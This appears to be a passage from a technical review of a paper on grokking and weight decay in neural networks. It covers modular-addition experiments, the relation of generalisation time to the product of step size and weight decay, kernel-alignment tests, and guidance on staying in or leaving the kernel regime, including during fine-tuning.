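The paper tests the predictions on addition modulo 23, using 7,560 combinations of step size η and weight decay λ, with 24,000 updates each. At weak decay, networks generalised if ηλ was above about 1.1 × 10^(-4). Decay at this rate would by itself shrink the weights to 7 per cent of their initial size over the whole run. The time at which test accuracy began to rise was proportional to 1/(ηλ), as predicted. For a loss summed over the examples, the fitted limit for generalisation was λ ≈ 3.0, and training accuracy failed above about 3.5. In 1,890 runs with a small Transformer, the time to generalise depended on ηλ in the same way, although the theory does not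 apply to that architecture.

The fit tests the shape of the boundary but not how much the kernel grows. The fitted starting strength and threshold differ by only 0.03 per cent, and the formula doesn't match the measured times without a free factor of about 25.

Fixed kernels can also produce the dependence on 1/(ηλ), so it is not evidence of feature learning either. The paper cites a proof by Xu, Vardi and Safran that ridge regression can grok. In the two-input example, the network's random initial output at other inputs fades long after the training predictions have settled, so test error can improve late even if the kernel never changes.

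Two other experiments give better evidence that the kernel matters. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the kernel developed a clearer periodic structure after the training accuracy had levelled off. The second experiment used 40 pairs of networks. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra loss term that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. The networks with the extra term reached 50 per cent test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This result supports a causal role for the kernel, but it does not specifically support the one-direction model, because the extra term changed many parts of the kernel at once.

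### When to stay in the kernel regime

The equivalence lets users predict what a penalty will do. *Canonical Regularisation* lists optimal shrinkage, calibrated uncertainty and a principled treatment of label noise among its benefits. To keep these benefits, a user can stop training before the activation patterns change too much, or use an anchored penalty in a wide network. If the data set is small enough to solve the linear system directly, kernel ridge regression gives the same predictions and doesn't require choosing a width or stopping time.

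Leaving the kernel regime makes sense if the target depends on a few directions among many, as in the task of Wei and colleagues, or on structure that the initial kernel represents poorly, as in modular addition. Training must then run for several multiples of 1/(ηλ) updates, and a flat test error before that point is weak evidence that the network will not improve. Wei and colleagues measured the share of activation patterns that had changed, which directly indicates whether a ReLU network is still close to its initial kernel.

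Fine-tuning a pretrained network is a different case, because its initial weights already contain useful features. *Canonical Regularisation* proves, for smooth activation functions, that once features change, even an anchored penalty shifts the solution away from the one gradient flow would find, and that this shift does not vanish as λ goes to zero. It proposes penalising the squared length of the path the weights travel during training. Under exact gradient flow, this amounts to early stopping.
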